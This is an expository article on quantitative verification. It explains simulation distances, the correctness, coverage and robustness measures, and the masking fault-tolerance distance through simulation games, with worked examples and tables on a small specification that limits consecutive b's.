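# Simulation distances, quantitative refinement and model measuring: putting a number on how well a system meets its specification

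## Specifications, implementations and the simulation game

Formal verification checks, by proof or exhaustive search, whether a system behaves as its specification requires. The specification describes the behaviour that the designers permit. The implementation is what they built, such as a circuit, a communication protocol, a program or a policy (a rule, often a trained neural network, that chooses an agent's actions from its observations). A standard verification tool compares the two and returns yes or no. Simulation distances replace that answer with a number for how well the implementation fits the specification. Refinement distances do the same for two specifications, one of which is meant to be a stricter version of the other. Model measuring finds how much a system can change before the yes-or-no answer changes.

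A yes-or-no check does not measure how far a system falls short of its specification. *Computing Branching Distances Using Quantitative Games* (Fahrenberg, Legay and Quaas, 2019) gives the example of a railway crossing whose gates must close 60 seconds before the train arrives. One model of the crossing guarantees the full 60 seconds, a second guarantees 58, and a third may leave only one. A model checker, a program that compares models with specifications, rejects the second and third with the same answer, though the second may be acceptable in practice and the third is dangerous. If distance is measured in missing seconds, the three models are at distances 0, 2 and 59 from the specification.

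A yes-or-no verdict also hides differences between correct systems. Suppose the rule is that every request must receive a grant. Černý, Henzinger and Radhakrishna point out in *Quantitative Simulation Games* that, of two systems that keep the rule, one may grant requests faster or issue fewer unnecessary grants. Among the systems that break it, some still serve most requests in the long run. These differences matter to an engineer choosing between candidates. The three researchers set out the general method in a companion paper, *Simulation Distances* (2010), and the idea is still spreading to new kinds of machine. *Tree Automata Acceptance up to Measurable Defect* (2026) relaxes what it calls the "rigid" notion of acceptance, so that an automaton can accept a branching structure within a set distance of one it would accept outright.

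### Transition systems and traces

A comparison needs both systems in the same form, and Černý and colleagues use the transition system. This is a tuple (Q, Σ, E, q₀), where Q is a finite set of states, Σ a finite alphabet of labels, E the set of labelled moves between states and q₀ the initial state. A triple (q, σ, r) in E means that the system can go from state q to state r while emitting the label σ. Every state must have at least one move out of it, so a run never ends. The trace of a run is the infinite sequence of labels that the system emits. The model does not include clock times or probabilities, so the railway crossing would need a richer one.

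The running example is a small specification from the same paper, called S1, which expresses the rule "never more than two b's in a row". Its three states, 0, 1 and 2, count the b's emitted since the last a. A move labelled b leads from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, and a move labelled a leads from every state back to 0. State 2 has no move labelled b, so S1 cannot emit a third b in a row. S1 permits an endless string of a's, an endless repetition of b, a, and irregular mixtures with no more than two b's in a row.

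The usual standard of correctness for such systems is trace inclusion, which requires every trace of the implementation to be a trace of the specification. The implementation need not produce everything the specification permits; for example, a system that emits only a's satisfies S1.

### Playing the game on S1

Simulation, which Robin Milner introduced in 1971, is a stricter standard. A specification simulates an implementation if it can match every move the implementation makes, step by step, for ever. Formally, this means there is a relation H, a set of pairs that each join a state of the implementation to a state of the specification, which satisfies two conditions. First, H contains the pair of starting states. Second, whenever H contains a pair (s, s′) and the implementation has a move from s to t with label σ, the specification has a move from s′ to some t′ with the same label, such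 that (t, t′) is also in H.

An equivalent definition takes the form of a game, and the game is what the later theory puts prices on. Kučera and Jančar, in *Equivalence-Checking on Infinite-State Systems*, describe it with two tokens, one on the starting state of each system. In each round the implementation player moves the first token along any available move. The specification player must then move the second token along a move with the same label. If the specification player ever has no such move, the implementation player wins. If play goes on for ever, the specification player wins. The specification simulates the implementation exactly when the specification player can win however the other side plays. The relation H, where there is one, amounts to a set of instructions for doing so: always answer in such a way that the two tokens stand on a pair in H. (Readers who turn to *Simulation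 Distances* will find the two players' aims swapped in one sentence about this game; *Quantitative Simulation Games* has them the right way round.)

The first example is an implementation that repeats b, b, a. It has three states, p₀, p₁ and p₂, with one move out of each. In round one it emits b, and the specification player answers by moving from state 0 of S1 to state 1. In round two it emits b again, and the specification player moves from 1 to 2. In round three it emits a, and the specification player moves from 2 back to 0. Both tokens are now where they started. Since the implementation has no other moves, every later cycle is the same and the specification player wins. The relation H pairs p₀ with 0, p₁ with 1 and p₂ with 2.

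Now let the implementation repeat b, b, b, a. The first two rounds go as before and leave the second token on state 2. In round three the implementation emits a third b. State 2 offers only a, so the specification player cannot answer, the game ends, and S1 does not simulate this system.

The specification player loses in round three, just as it would against a system that emits b forever. That second system is clearly worse, since the first returns to an a every fourth step, but the two games are identical up to the point where they stop. The specification player also loses against a system that repeats b, b, a a million times, makes one error, and then behaves perfectly forever. The game ends at the first unmatched label, so later behaviour doesn't affect the result. Černý and colleagues fix this by letting the specification player continue with a cheating move, a match that the specification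 does not allow, which incurs a penalty.

### Why simulation, when trace inclusion is the usual standard

If the specification simulates the implementation, trace inclusion follows. Any trace of the implementation is a series of moves that its player could make in the game, and the specification player's answers produce the same trace in the specification. The converse does not hold. Kesten, Piterman and Pnueli (2003), in *Bridging the Gap Between Fair Simulation and Trace Inclusion*, show this with two small systems named EARLY and LATE. Both display 0, then 1, then either 2 or 3, so they have the same traces. EARLY branches at the first step, moving to one of two different states that both display 1, while LATE has a single state that displays 1 and branches after it.

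Let LATE be the implementation and EARLY the specification. When LATE moves to 1, the specification player must pick one of EARLY's two matching states, which fixes whether 2 or 3 comes next. The implementation player then moves to the other value and wins. With the roles swapped, the specification player can always match, so LATE simulates EARLY. Under trace inclusion, the specification player would see the entire trace before choosing a matching one, but in the simulation game they must match each label without knowing the next.

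So a failed simulation does not prove that the implementation has a forbidden trace, and a distance built on the game can be above zero even when the specification permits all of the system's traces. Kesten and colleagues show that adding auxiliary variables to the implementation, including some that predict its later choices, can remove this mismatch. Kučera and Jančar note that simulation and trace inclusion coincide for deterministic systems, in which no state has two moves with the same label. S1 and the two cycles above are deterministic, so the mismatch does not arise for them.

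Simulation is useful because it takes less computation to check than trace inclusion. A program that checks trace inclusion may have to keep track of every set of states in which the specification could be after a given string of labels, and a specification with n states has 2ⁿ such sets. Simulation needs only pairs of states. Henzinger, Kupferman and Rajamani, in *Fair simulation* (2002), explain that a computer can check simulation in polynomial time because it relates each state to its immediate successors, whereas trace inclusion has no local definition. Deciding trace inclusion is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems. For this reason van Glabbeek and Ploeger, in *Correcting a Space-Efficient Simulation Algorithm*, call simulation a favourite way of establishing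 trace inclusion. Kesten and colleagues wanted to check a model of four processes against a model of three, the smaller one with about 1,800 states and with extra conditions requiring certain events to keep recurring, and they judged the standard route to trace inclusion "hopelessly expensive".

The known algorithms for simulation still take time that grows roughly with the square of the size of the systems, and this probably will not improve. Groote and Martens (2024) prove in *A Quadratic Lower Bound for Simulation* that an algorithm with any exponent below 2 would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no method for solving logical satisfiability problems does much better than brute force.

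### The long-run average

Once moves carry prices, an infinite play produces an infinite sequence of costs v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on, and something has to turn that sequence into a single number. The plain sum will not do, because a system that errs once in a thousand steps and a system that errs at every step both run up an infinite total. Černý and colleagues take the long-run average:

LimAvg = lim inf, as n → ∞, of (1/n) · (v₀ + v₁ + … + vₙ₋₁)

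The value of a play is its long-run average cost per step, found by averaging the costs of the first n steps and letting n grow. Some averages never settle, so the definition uses the "lim inf", the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning. This gives every play a value.

Suppose that a fault counts as 1 and any other step as 0, and that the third step in every four is a fault, as in the cycle b, b, b, a. The running averages are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 2/7, 1/4, and they converge to 1/4. If the only fault occurs at the first step, the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and they converge to 0. A limitation of the long-run average is therefore that any finite number of errors has no effect on it, however bad the start. When early errors matter most, the alternative is a discounted sum, which gives each step less weight than the one before.

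The implementation player now tries to maximize the average, and the specification player tries to minimize it. The distance is the value of the game when both play optimally.

### Why the distance has a direction

Simulation distance depends on direction, and it should. The distance from the cycle b, b, a to S1 is zero because S1 simulates the cycle. If the roles are reversed and S1 is the system to match, S1 can start with an a, which the cycle cannot match. The first result shows that the cycle never breaks the rule, and the second shows that it leaves out behaviour the rule permits. A symmetric distance would have to combine the two, and would then penalize an implementation for not using everything the rule permits.

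de Alfaro, Majumdar and colleagues (2008), in *Game Refinement Relations and Metrics*, supply the general notion, a directed metric. It is a function d, never negative, that meets two conditions:

- d(x, x) = 0 for every system x
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) for all systems x, y and z

The distance need not satisfy d(x, y) = d(y, x), and two different systems may lie at distance zero. The second condition, the triangle inequality, makes the distance useful to people who build in stages. If a program lies within 0.1 of a detailed design, and the design lies within 0.05 of the original specification, then the program lies within 0.15 of the specification, and nobody has to compare the two directly. Černý and colleagues prove both conditions for the distance that counts an implementation's errors. They formally define this distance from the implementation to the specification, although their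 introduction sometimes words it the other way.

Symmetric distances generalise bisimulation, a relation whose game lets the first player choose in each round which of the two systems to move in. They suit cases where two systems should behave identically, and they can be easier to compute. For deterministic systems, according to Groote and Martens, checking whether two systems match in both directions takes almost linear time, while checking a single direction takes quadratic time if the hypothesis about satisfiability is true. One-way distances are used for specifications because a specification defines what an implementation may do, and doing only some of it is not a fault.

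### What a number can answer

Once the penalties and the direction of comparison are fixed, the correctness distance measures how far a system falls short of its specification. It assigns different values to the cycle b, b, b, a and the system that emits b for ever. Reversing the roles of system and specification gives the coverage distance, which measures how much of the permitted behaviour a system offers. The cycle b, b, a scores badly on coverage because it produces only one trace, while S1 permits infinitely many.

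*Measuring Masking Fault-Tolerance* (2018) observes that neither of these accounts for faults from outside. How much disturbance a system tolerates is a separate question, which arises only if the system is correct to begin with. A system that emits only a's still obeys the rule of S1 after one stray b, but a system that repeats the cycle b, b, a does not, because replacing an a with a b puts three b's in a row. The robustness distance measures this tolerance as a share of steps. Model measuring expresses a related tolerance as a stability radius, the largest distance within which every altered version of a system gets the same verdict as the original.

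## Scoring an incorrect system by its errors

In the simulation game of Černý and colleagues, the specification player can cheat so that the game continues after a mismatch. When the implementation emits a label that the specification does not offer, the specification player follows an edge from its current state but emits the implementation's label instead of the edge's own. For example, the only edge from state 2 of S1 leads back to state 0 and is labelled a. If the implementation emits b, the specification player takes that edge, emits b, and incurs a penalty. The correctness distance is the rate at which the implementation can force such penalties.

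### The definition

The construction starts by modifying the specification. For every edge (s, σ, s′) and every label α other than σ, add a cheating edge (s, α, s′) with weight 2. The original edges have weight 0, and so do all the edges of the implementation, which stays as it was. The two players then play the simulation game on this pair, and the cost of a play is its long-run average. The correctness distance from an implementation I to a specification S is the value of that game:

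d(I, S) = sup over π₁, inf over π₂, of LimAvg(π₁, π₂)

Here π₁ ranges over the strategies of the implementation player and π₂ over those of the specification player. LimAvg(π₁, π₂) is the long-run average cost of the play the two strategies produce.

A cheat has weight 2 because each round has two moves, one by each player, and the average is taken over moves. If the weight were 1, a specification player who cheated in every round would produce the weights 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., which average 1/2. With a weight of 2 the average is 1, and in general it equals the number of errors per round, which is also the number of errors per label emitted. Radhakrishna (2014), in *Quantitative Specifications for Verification and Synthesis*, gives an error weight 1 and doubles it when he builds the game, which is equivalent. Every state has at least one outgoing edge, so a cheating move is always available, the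 game never gets stuck, and the distance lies between 0 and 1.

Cheating changes only the label, so the token must still follow an existing edge of the specification. In *Quantitative Simulation Games*, Černý and colleagues mention that one could also let the specification player use a completely new edge. This would make no difference for S1, because the best place to land is state 0, where the count of b's restarts, and every state of S1 already has an edge to state 0.

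The distance describes the worst case. For example, a system might be able to emit a's indefinitely but also to switch permanently to emitting b's. The implementation player will make the switch, so the system gets the same distance as one that emits b's from the start. Transition systems of this kind contain no probabilities, so the distance does not depend on how often the switch would happen in practice.

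In these games, each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current position, which makes the distance much easier to calculate by hand. When both players use such strategies on finite systems, the play eventually repeats a cycle, and the distance is the number of cheats in the cycle divided by the number of rounds in it.

### Three systems that break the rule of S1

S1 forbids more than two b's in a row. The first example is a system that emits b forever. The specification player moves from state 0 to state 1 in round one and from 1 to 2 in round two, both without penalty. In round three the only available edge leads back to 0, and the player cheats by taking it. The six moves have penalties of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2 and return the tokens to where they began, so the distance is 2/6, or 1/3. No other strategy can lower this, because S1 has no state from which the player can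 match three b's in a row without cheating.

The second system repeats b, b, b, a. The third b costs a cheat, which puts the token on state 0, and the a that follows is free. That makes one cheat in four rounds and a distance of 1/4. The third system repeats b, b, b, b, a. Again the third b costs a cheat. The fourth b is free, because after the cheat the token stands on state 0 and S1 permits two more b's from there. The a is free as well, and the distance is 1/5. (The 2010 paper's table of these results has its two system columns the wrong way round; Radhakrishna corrects the order.)

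The worst possible score against S1 is 1/3 for a system that emits only a's and b's, because an a never requires a cheat and a b requires one at most every third time. If the rule allowed nine b's in a row, a system that emits b forever would need one cheat in ten rounds and would score only 1/10. A distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the specification, since 0.1 from one specification may be a more complete failure than 0.3 from another.

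### Longer runs of b's

The same reasoning gives the distance for any system that repeats n b's followed by one a. Each cycle starts with the token on state 0, because an a always leads there.

Every strategy needs at least ⌊n/3⌋ cheats to get through a cycle, where ⌊n/3⌋ is n/3 rounded down. The n b's contain ⌊n/3⌋ separate blocks of three consecutive b's, and each block contains at least one cheat, because three honest b's in a row are impossible.

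A player who cheats on every third b and on nothing else needs exactly that many. Each cycle has n + 1 rounds, so

d = ⌊n/3⌋ / (n + 1)

| b's before each a | Cheats per cycle | Rounds per cycle | Distance from S1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | 2/7 |

The distance shrinks as the violation grows from three b's to five. Černý and colleagues call the drop from 1/4 to 1/5 surprising. The sixth b needs a second cheat, which raises the distance to 2/7. The distance then falls again, to 1/4 for seven b's and 2/9 for eight, so a system that always emits eight b's in a row scores better than one that always emits three. As n grows, the distance approaches 1/3, the value for endless b's.

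This happens because the distance counts corrections per step and ignores how severe a violation is. Changing the third b of b, b, b, a to an a makes the cycle legal. The cycle b, b, b, b, b, a also needs only one change, which turns it into b, b, a, b, b, a, but that correction is spread over six steps instead of four. The ranking makes sense to an engineer who cares about the number of corrections, but it is backwards for one whose machine overheats a little more with each consecutive b. The remedy in that case is to weight errors differently.

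The oddity affects only systems with a fixed run length. Suppose a system may emit any number of b's up to n before each a. The implementation player can then choose the run length with the most errors per step. When n is 3, 4 or 5, the best choice is three b's, and the distance is 1/4. When n is 6, 7 or 8, the best choice is six b's, and the distance is 2/7. Adding behaviour to a system can never lower its distance, by the triangle inequality, because the smaller system is at distance zero from the larger one.

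A correction here replaces one label with another and cannot insert or delete labels, so a system that merely slips out of step can score badly. Suppose the specification alternates a, b, a, b for ever and the implementation alternates b, a, b, a. Every label is wrong when it appears, so the distance is 1, the worst possible, although the implementation does just what it should one step late. Measures that compare whole traces can give a smaller distance. *Asymptotic Hausdorff and Language Similarity* (Fisman and Meirom, 2026) defines a distance between sets of finite words by the share of letters that one would have to insert, delete or replace, in the limit of long words. This distance is 0 whenever some fixed number of edits is enough to turn any word in either set into a word in the other. Turning b, a, …, b, a into a, b, …, a, b takes two edits whatever the length (delete the first b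 and add one at the end), so the two patterns are at distance 0. However, Fisman and Meirom prove that calculating their distance is PSPACE-hard even for regular languages, the sets of words that finite automata can recognise.

### False alarms

Because simulation is stricter than trace inclusion, the correctness distance can penalize a system for errors it never makes. Radhakrishna shows how large the penalty can be with a small pair of systems, much like EARLY and LATE. The implementation emits a, then either b or c, and returns to its start. The specification permits the same traces, but it has two edges labelled a, one leading to a state that offers only b and the other leading to a state that offers only c.

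In the game, the implementation player opens with a. The specification player must then choose one of the two edges, which commits it to a next label. The implementation player sees the choice and emits the other label, so the specification player has to cheat, and both tokens return to the start. The specification player cheats once every two rounds, so the distance is 1/2, even though the specification permits every trace of the implementation. The system that emits b forever against S1 has a smaller distance, 1/3, although that system continually breaks S1's rule.

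A system can even get a distance of 1 when its specification permits every sequence of labels it can emit. Take a specification over the labels b and c with three states. The starting state offers both labels, state B offers only b, and state C offers only c. From each of them, the player may move to B or C. This specification permits every sequence of b's and c's, since a player who knows the next label can move to a state that offers it. Now let the implementation be a single state that can emit b or c at every step. The specification player has to choose between B and C before seeing the next label, so from the second round on, the implementation player can always emit the label that is not on offer. The specification player then has to cheat in each of those rounds, which gives a distance of 1.

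The distance may be higher than the share of labels one would have to replace in the system's worst trace, but it is never lower, because a specification player who knew the whole trace in advance could always do at least as well as one who learns it label by label. *Distances for Weighted Transition Systems* (2011) extends this point to a broad family of distances. It shows that, just as trace inclusion does not imply simulation, there is a gap between distances that compare traces and distances that compare moves.

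With a deterministic specification such as S1, the specification player never has to guess the system's future moves, so every system whose traces the specification permits has distance 0. The positive distances in the table therefore all reflect real violations.

A specification need not be deterministic to avoid false alarms. It is enough for it to be history-deterministic, meaning that some rule that looks only at the labels emitted so far can always pick a safe edge. Such a specification may contain several edges with the same label, as long as the past settles which one to take. The specification with the two a-edges fails this test, because nothing before the a indicates whether b or c will follow. *History-Determinism vs Fair Simulation* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) shows that, over all labelled transition systems, a specification is history-deterministic exactly when it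 simulates every system whose traces it permits, and proves the same for most of the usual classes of automata. An engineer can therefore test a specification for false alarms before measuring anything against it. The test takes polynomial time for specifications of the type used here. *Checking History-Determinism is NP-hard for Parity Automata* (2023) shows that it is NP-hard for parity automata, which rank their states and accept or reject a run by the highest rank that keeps recurring. The paper also notes that history-deterministic parity automata can be smaller than deterministic ones, which is a reason to accept the weaker property.

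Neither property protects an incorrect system from an inflated score. Even when the specification is deterministic, the specification player may have to guess when it cheats. Suppose the specification permits only the pairs b, b and c, c, in any order, and the implementation repeats an a followed by either b or c. Replacing each a with the label that follows it would make any trace legal with one correction every two steps, a rate of 1/2. But the specification player has to cheat on the a before it knows the next label. Whichever label it guesses, the implementation can choose the other and force it to cheat again, so the distance is 1. S1 avoids this problem because state 0 is the best state to move to whatever follows.

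Radhakrishna proves that the distance is 0 whenever the specification simulates the system, whatever the penalties for errors. The converse is false, because a system that emits b, b, b and then only a's breaks the rule of S1 once and still has distance 0. For finite systems of the kind described so far, distance 0 means that the specification player can keep the number of cheats in every play below some fixed bound.

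### When the specification demands that something keeps happening

S1 is a safety rule, which means that any run that breaks it does so at a definite step. A liveness rule requires something to happen eventually or repeatedly, such as a grant for every request. No finite part of a run can break it, because the grant might still come.

To express liveness, Černý and colleagues attach a fairness condition to a transition system. The simpler kind, a Büchi condition, marks some of the states and requires a run to visit marked states infinitely often. A Streett condition consists of pairs of sets of states, and requires any run that visits the first set of a pair infinitely often to visit the second infinitely often too. A run that meets its condition is called fair. The game then also requires the specification's run to be fair whenever the implementation's run is fair. If the specification player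 violates this, the play's value is the maximum, 1, however few cheats it contained. Radhakrishna sets the value to infinity instead. Otherwise the value is the long-run average, as before. The discounted sum does not combine well with fairness, since it depends mostly on the early steps of a run, while fairness depends only on the infinite remainder.

In one example, the implementation alternates between a and b. The specification has a central state with two loops, each two steps long. The left loop emits b twice, so the specification player must cheat once per loop. The right loop emits an a and a b in the wrong order, so it requires two cheats. If the player could always take the left loop, the distance would be 1/2, but the fairness condition requires taking the right loop infinitely often.

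Infinitely often need not mean regularly. The specification player can take the right loop on the first, second, fourth, eighth and sixteenth turns, and so on, at ever longer intervals. The extra cheats become so rare that they vanish from the average, the run is still fair, and the distance is 1/2 after all. But this strategy has to count intervals that grow without limit, so it needs unbounded memory. A player with a memory of size m can at best take the right loop once in every m turns. Those m turns last 2m rounds and contain m − 1 cheap loops and one expensive one, so the average is

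((m − 1) · 1 + 2) / (2m) = 1/2 + 1/(2m)

With m = 1, the player must always go right, and the average is 1. With m = 10 the average is 0.55, and with m = 100 it is 0.505. The distance is the limit of these averages, which no player with finite memory can attain.

The fairness condition does not affect the final number here, and the same mechanism can hide a complete failure. Take the rule that every request must eventually receive a grant, written as a specification with a marked idle state and an unmarked pending state. A request leads from idle to pending, only a grant leads back, and the specification may stay in pending for any length of time. Now consider a server that receives requests forever and never grants one. The specification player can wait in pending without cheating, and cheat along the grant edge to visit idle at ever longer intervals. The run is fair and the share of cheats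 tends to zero, so this server has correctness distance 0. The maximum penalty for an unfair run does not prevent this, because a cheating player can follow any edge under any label and so can always reach the marked states, provided the specification has a fair run.

A designer can make the distance reflect such failures by limiting the wait. If the rule requires a grant within two steps of each request, a server that repeats one request and two idle steps forces one cheat every three steps, so its distance is 1/3.

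## Scoring a correct system by coverage and fault tolerance

The correctness distance is 0 for every system that S1 simulates, so it does not distinguish between correct systems. Černý and colleagues define two further distances that do, the coverage and robustness distances.

### Coverage

The coverage distance is the correctness distance with the two systems swapped:

d_cov(I, S) = d(S, I)

The specification now moves first and keeps its original edges. The implementation must match each label, but it may cheat to do so and incur the usual penalty. The distance is therefore determined by the permitted behaviour that is hardest for the implementation to match.

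The system that emits only a's has one state and one edge. S1 can repeat b, b, a forever. The system has to cheat on both b's but can match the a, so it cheats in two of every three rounds. S1 can't force more cheating than this because it must emit an a at least every third step, so the coverage distance is 2/3.

A second correct system, I2, never emits two b's in a row. From its starting state r₀, an a leads back to r₀ and a b leads to r₁. From r₁, the only move is an a back to r₀. When S1 emits b, b, a, I2 matches the first b by moving to r₁, cheats on the second b while moving back to r₀, and matches the a. It cheats once in three rounds, and its coverage distance is 1/3.

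Coverage measures the distance to the furthest missing behaviour, not the number of missing traces. Suppose a specification lets the environment send the request r₁ forever, and two implementations rule this out. One accepts only r₁ and r₂ in alternation, and the other accepts only r₂. Černý and colleagues rate the first more highly because it needs a correction at every other step to match the endless r₁, while the second needs one at every step.

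This explains why the cycle b, b, a does so badly. S1 can emit a, a, b for ever, which makes every label of the cycle wrong, so the coverage distance is 1. The system that emits only a's also has just one trace, but it does better, since S1 cannot avoid emitting some a's. (The 2010 papers list coverage distances of 3/4 for the cycle b, b, b, a and 4/5 for b, b, b, b, a. Those are the costs when S1 emits nothing but a's. By adding a b at the point where the cycle expects an a, S1 can make every label wrong, so by the definition both values should be 1.)

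Černý and colleagues use coverage to measure how far an implementation restricts its users. Their specification requires a grant in the same step as a request or in the next one, and forbids a grant in any step where the environment sends a cancel signal. An implementation can meet this specification more easily by refusing cancels. One that accepts no cancels has a coverage distance of 1/2. A design that refuses cancels during a request and the following step scores 1/4, as does one that refuses them only during a request. A fourth design, which accepts every input the specification accepts, scores 0.

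### The robustness game

In the robustness game, a fault is a step at which the implementation follows one of its own edges but emits the wrong label. It could stand for a hardware error, a mistaken assumption about the environment or an attack. Each round has three parts:

1. The specification player decides whether to permit a fault in this round. Forbidding it incurs a penalty and permitting it is free.
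2. The implementation player takes an ordinary edge or, if the specification player has permitted a fault, a faulty one.
3. The specification player matches the label with an edge of the specification.

There is no cheating in this game. If the specification player cannot match a label, play moves to an error state for ever and the value is 1. Otherwise, the value is the share of rounds in which the specification player forbids a fault. In engineering terms, these are the steps at which the designer would have to shield the system. A lower robustness distance means a more robust system. (Model measuring can express this distance as a special case.)

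For the system that emits only a's, the specification player permits a fault in round one. The implementation player uses it to emit a b, and the specification's token moves to state 1 of S1. The same thing happens in round two, and the token moves to state 2. A third b in a row would break the rule and lose the specification player the game, so it forbids a fault in round three. The system emits an a, and the token returns to state 0. The specification player has to forbid one fault in every three rounds, so the robustness distance is 1/3.

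I2 needs more protection from faults because it also emits b's without them. In round one, the specification player permits a fault, and I2 follows the edge from r₀ back to r₀ while emitting a b instead of an a. I2 can emit an ordinary b from r₀ at any time, so if a fault in round two produced a second b and left it in r₀, it could then break the rule with an ordinary b. The specification player therefore forbids a fault in round two, and I2 emits its ordinary b and moves to r₁. In round three, a fault would turn the coming a into a third b, so the specification player forbids that too. I2 emits an a, and both tokens return to where they started. The specification player has forbidden faults in two of the three rounds, which gives a distance of 2/3, and no other way of playing improves on this.

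When the implementation is S1 itself, the specification player must forbid a fault in every round, so the distance from S1 to itself is 1. The implementation's state records how many b's it has emitted since the last a, and a fault can make that record wrong. Suppose the specification player permits a fault at the start. The implementation follows the edge from state 0 back to itself but emits a b. The specification's count is now 1 while the implementation's is still 0, so the implementation can emit two more b's without another fault. The second of these is the third b in a row, which the specification player cannot match. In state 1, a fault leaves the implementation one ordinary b away from a violation, and in state 2 the faulty b violates the specification immediately.

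### Why the two measures pull apart

The table compares four correct systems. The first three rows give the values that Černý and colleagues report, and the values in the fourth follow from the same definitions.

| System | Coverage distance from S1 | Robustness distance from S1 |
|---|---|---|
| Emits only a's | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| I2, never two b's in a row | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| S1 itself | 0 | 1 |
| Repeats b, b, a | 1 | 1/3 |

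In the first three rows, better coverage comes with worse robustness. A system that uses all the freedom in S1 operates at the limit of the rule, where a fault at any step can lead to a violation, while a system that avoids b's keeps a margin. An engineer who looked only at coverage would choose the system with no margin, and one who looked only at the robustness distance would choose the system that does least, much as a trained agent may satisfy a safety rule by never acting.

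The two distances add up to 1 in those rows, but not in general. The cycle b, b, a covers S1 as badly as possible, yet it needs protection at only one step in three. A fault on either b produces a harmless extra a, so the specification player forbids a fault only when the a is due. A specification that permits every sequence of labels is at distance 0 from itself on both measures, since no fault can violate it. How much robustness a designer gives up for coverage depends on how restrictive the specification is.

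In the fourth row, the cycle and the system that emits only a's both have a robustness of 1/3, although a single stray b can break the rule only in the cycle. The scores are equal because the opponent in the game uses the permitted faults in the most damaging pattern, which can include several in a row. If faults are rare and far apart, the system that emits only a's is safer.

### Error-correcting codes

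Černý and colleagues test the robustness distance on three ways of sending a four-bit message over a noisy channel. The only faults are bits flipped during transmission. The specification is an ideal system that delivers the right message however many bits flip.

The simplest system sends the four bits as they are, so any flip corrupts the message. The Hamming(7,4) code adds three check bits, each recording whether a different group of three message bits has an odd number of 1s. The message 1100, for example, becomes 0111100. If the fifth bit flips on the way, the first and third checks fail while the second holds. The fifth bit is the only one covered by exactly those two checks, so the receiver flips it back. Triple modular redundancy sends every bit three times, and the receiver takes a majority vote.

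| System | Bits sent | Flips it can correct | Robustness distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4 | none | 1 |
| Hamming(7,4) | 7 | one in every block of seven | 6/7 |
| Triple modular redundancy | 12 | one in every group of three | 2/3 |

Each distance equals one minus the tolerated error rate. With the Hamming code, the specification player can permit faults until one occurs and must then forbid them for the rest of the block, so in the worst case it forbids them in six of the seven rounds. Engineers already knew these error rates, so the study checks the method against them, and the game computes the correct figures from the transition systems alone.

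The code can fail under random noise at the tolerated rate. The Hamming code corrects one flip in seven only if no block contains more than one. If each bit flips independently with probability 1/7, a block of seven has about a 26% chance of containing two or more flips, and every such block yields the wrong message.

### Objections to the robustness distance

One objection to the robustness distance is that a system can be at a non-zero distance from itself, as S1 is. Černý and colleagues note that, for any rational number between 0 and 1, it is easy to construct a system whose distance from itself is that number. The robustness distance is therefore not a directed metric, although it satisfies the triangle inequality. A low value also does not mean that a system resembles its specification.

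The triangle inequality is also less useful here than for the correctness distance. Suppose a designer treats I2 as an intermediate design between S1 and the final system, which emits only a's. The final system needs protection at every other step when measured against I2, so its distance from I2 is 1/2. I2 is at distance 2/3 from S1. The inequality therefore bounds the distance from the final system to S1 by 7/6, which is uninformative because no distance can exceed 1. The true distance is 1/3.

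Every incorrect system has a robustness distance of 1, even if it violates the specification only once, early on. The system that emits b for ever and the cycle b, b, b, a both score 1, and so does a system that emits b, b, b and then only a's, although its correctness distance is 0. S1 also scores 1, although it is correct. A score of 1 therefore doesn't show whether a system is correct, and that has to be checked separately.

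### The masking distance

Castro, D'Argenio, Demasi and Putruele propose an alternative, the masking distance, in *Measuring Masking Fault-Tolerance*. A system masks a fault if users cannot observe any of its consequences. The distance depends on how many faults it takes to produce a visible failure.

The engineer supplies two models. The nominal model describes the system without faults. The implementation contains the protective mechanisms and the faults, which are separate moves with their own labels. These moves can lead to any state, whereas in the robustness game a fault can only follow an existing edge under a wrong label.

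In each round, the refuter moves in either model, and the verifier must match the label in the other one, as in the game for bisimulation. If the refuter plays a fault, the verifier answers with a masking move, which leaves the nominal model's state unchanged. The refuter wins when the verifier cannot match an ordinary label. The value of a play is 1/(1 + k) if the refuter wins after k faults, and 0 if the refuter never wins. The refuter tries to maximize this value, so it looks for the smallest number of faults that leads to a failure.

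The paper's running example is a memory cell that stores one bit in three copies and reads out the majority value. All three copies start at 0. The refuter flips one copy, and the verifier masks the fault, since the majority is still 0. The refuter flips a second copy, and the verifier again makes a masking move. Then the refuter reads the memory and gets a 1. The nominal memory still holds 0, so the verifier has no matching move. The memory can mask one fault but fails after two, so the distance is 1/3.

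The four researchers built a tool that computes the distance, which Putruele, Demasi and colleagues (2022), in *MaskD*, describe separately. They ran it on five standard problems:

| Case study | Sizes | Masking distances |
|---|---|---|
| Memory cell | 3, 5, 7, 9 bits | 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 |
| Redundant modules with a perfect voter | 3, 5, 7, 9 modules | 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 |
| Dining philosophers | 2, 3, 4, 5 philosophers | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 |
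| Byzantine generals | 3, 4 generals | 1/2, 1/3 |
| Bounded retransmission protocol | 1, 3, 5, 7 retransmissions | 1/3, 1/5, 1/7, 1/9 |

In the dining philosophers problem, each philosopher needs both neighbouring forks to eat. All but one reach for the right fork first, which prevents deadlock. A fault makes one of these reach for the left fork first, and with two philosophers a single fault causes a deadlock. In the Byzantine generals problem, generals must agree on an order even though faults can turn some of them into traitors. Three generals cannot withstand one traitor, but four can. The retransmission protocol sends a file in chunks and resends lost chunks up to a fixed limit. Its distance depends on that limit and is the same for files of one, three and five chunks. The distance used for this protocol is a weak version, which ignores internal steps that users cannot see.

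Under the masking distance, every system is at distance 0 from itself, which resolves the objection about self-distance. This is partly by definition, because a nominal model contains no fault moves and comparing it with itself leaves nothing to mask. If the engineer adds to S1 a fault that resets its count from 2 to 0, the refuter can emit two b's, play the fault and emit a third b. One fault has then caused a failure, so the distance is 1/2.

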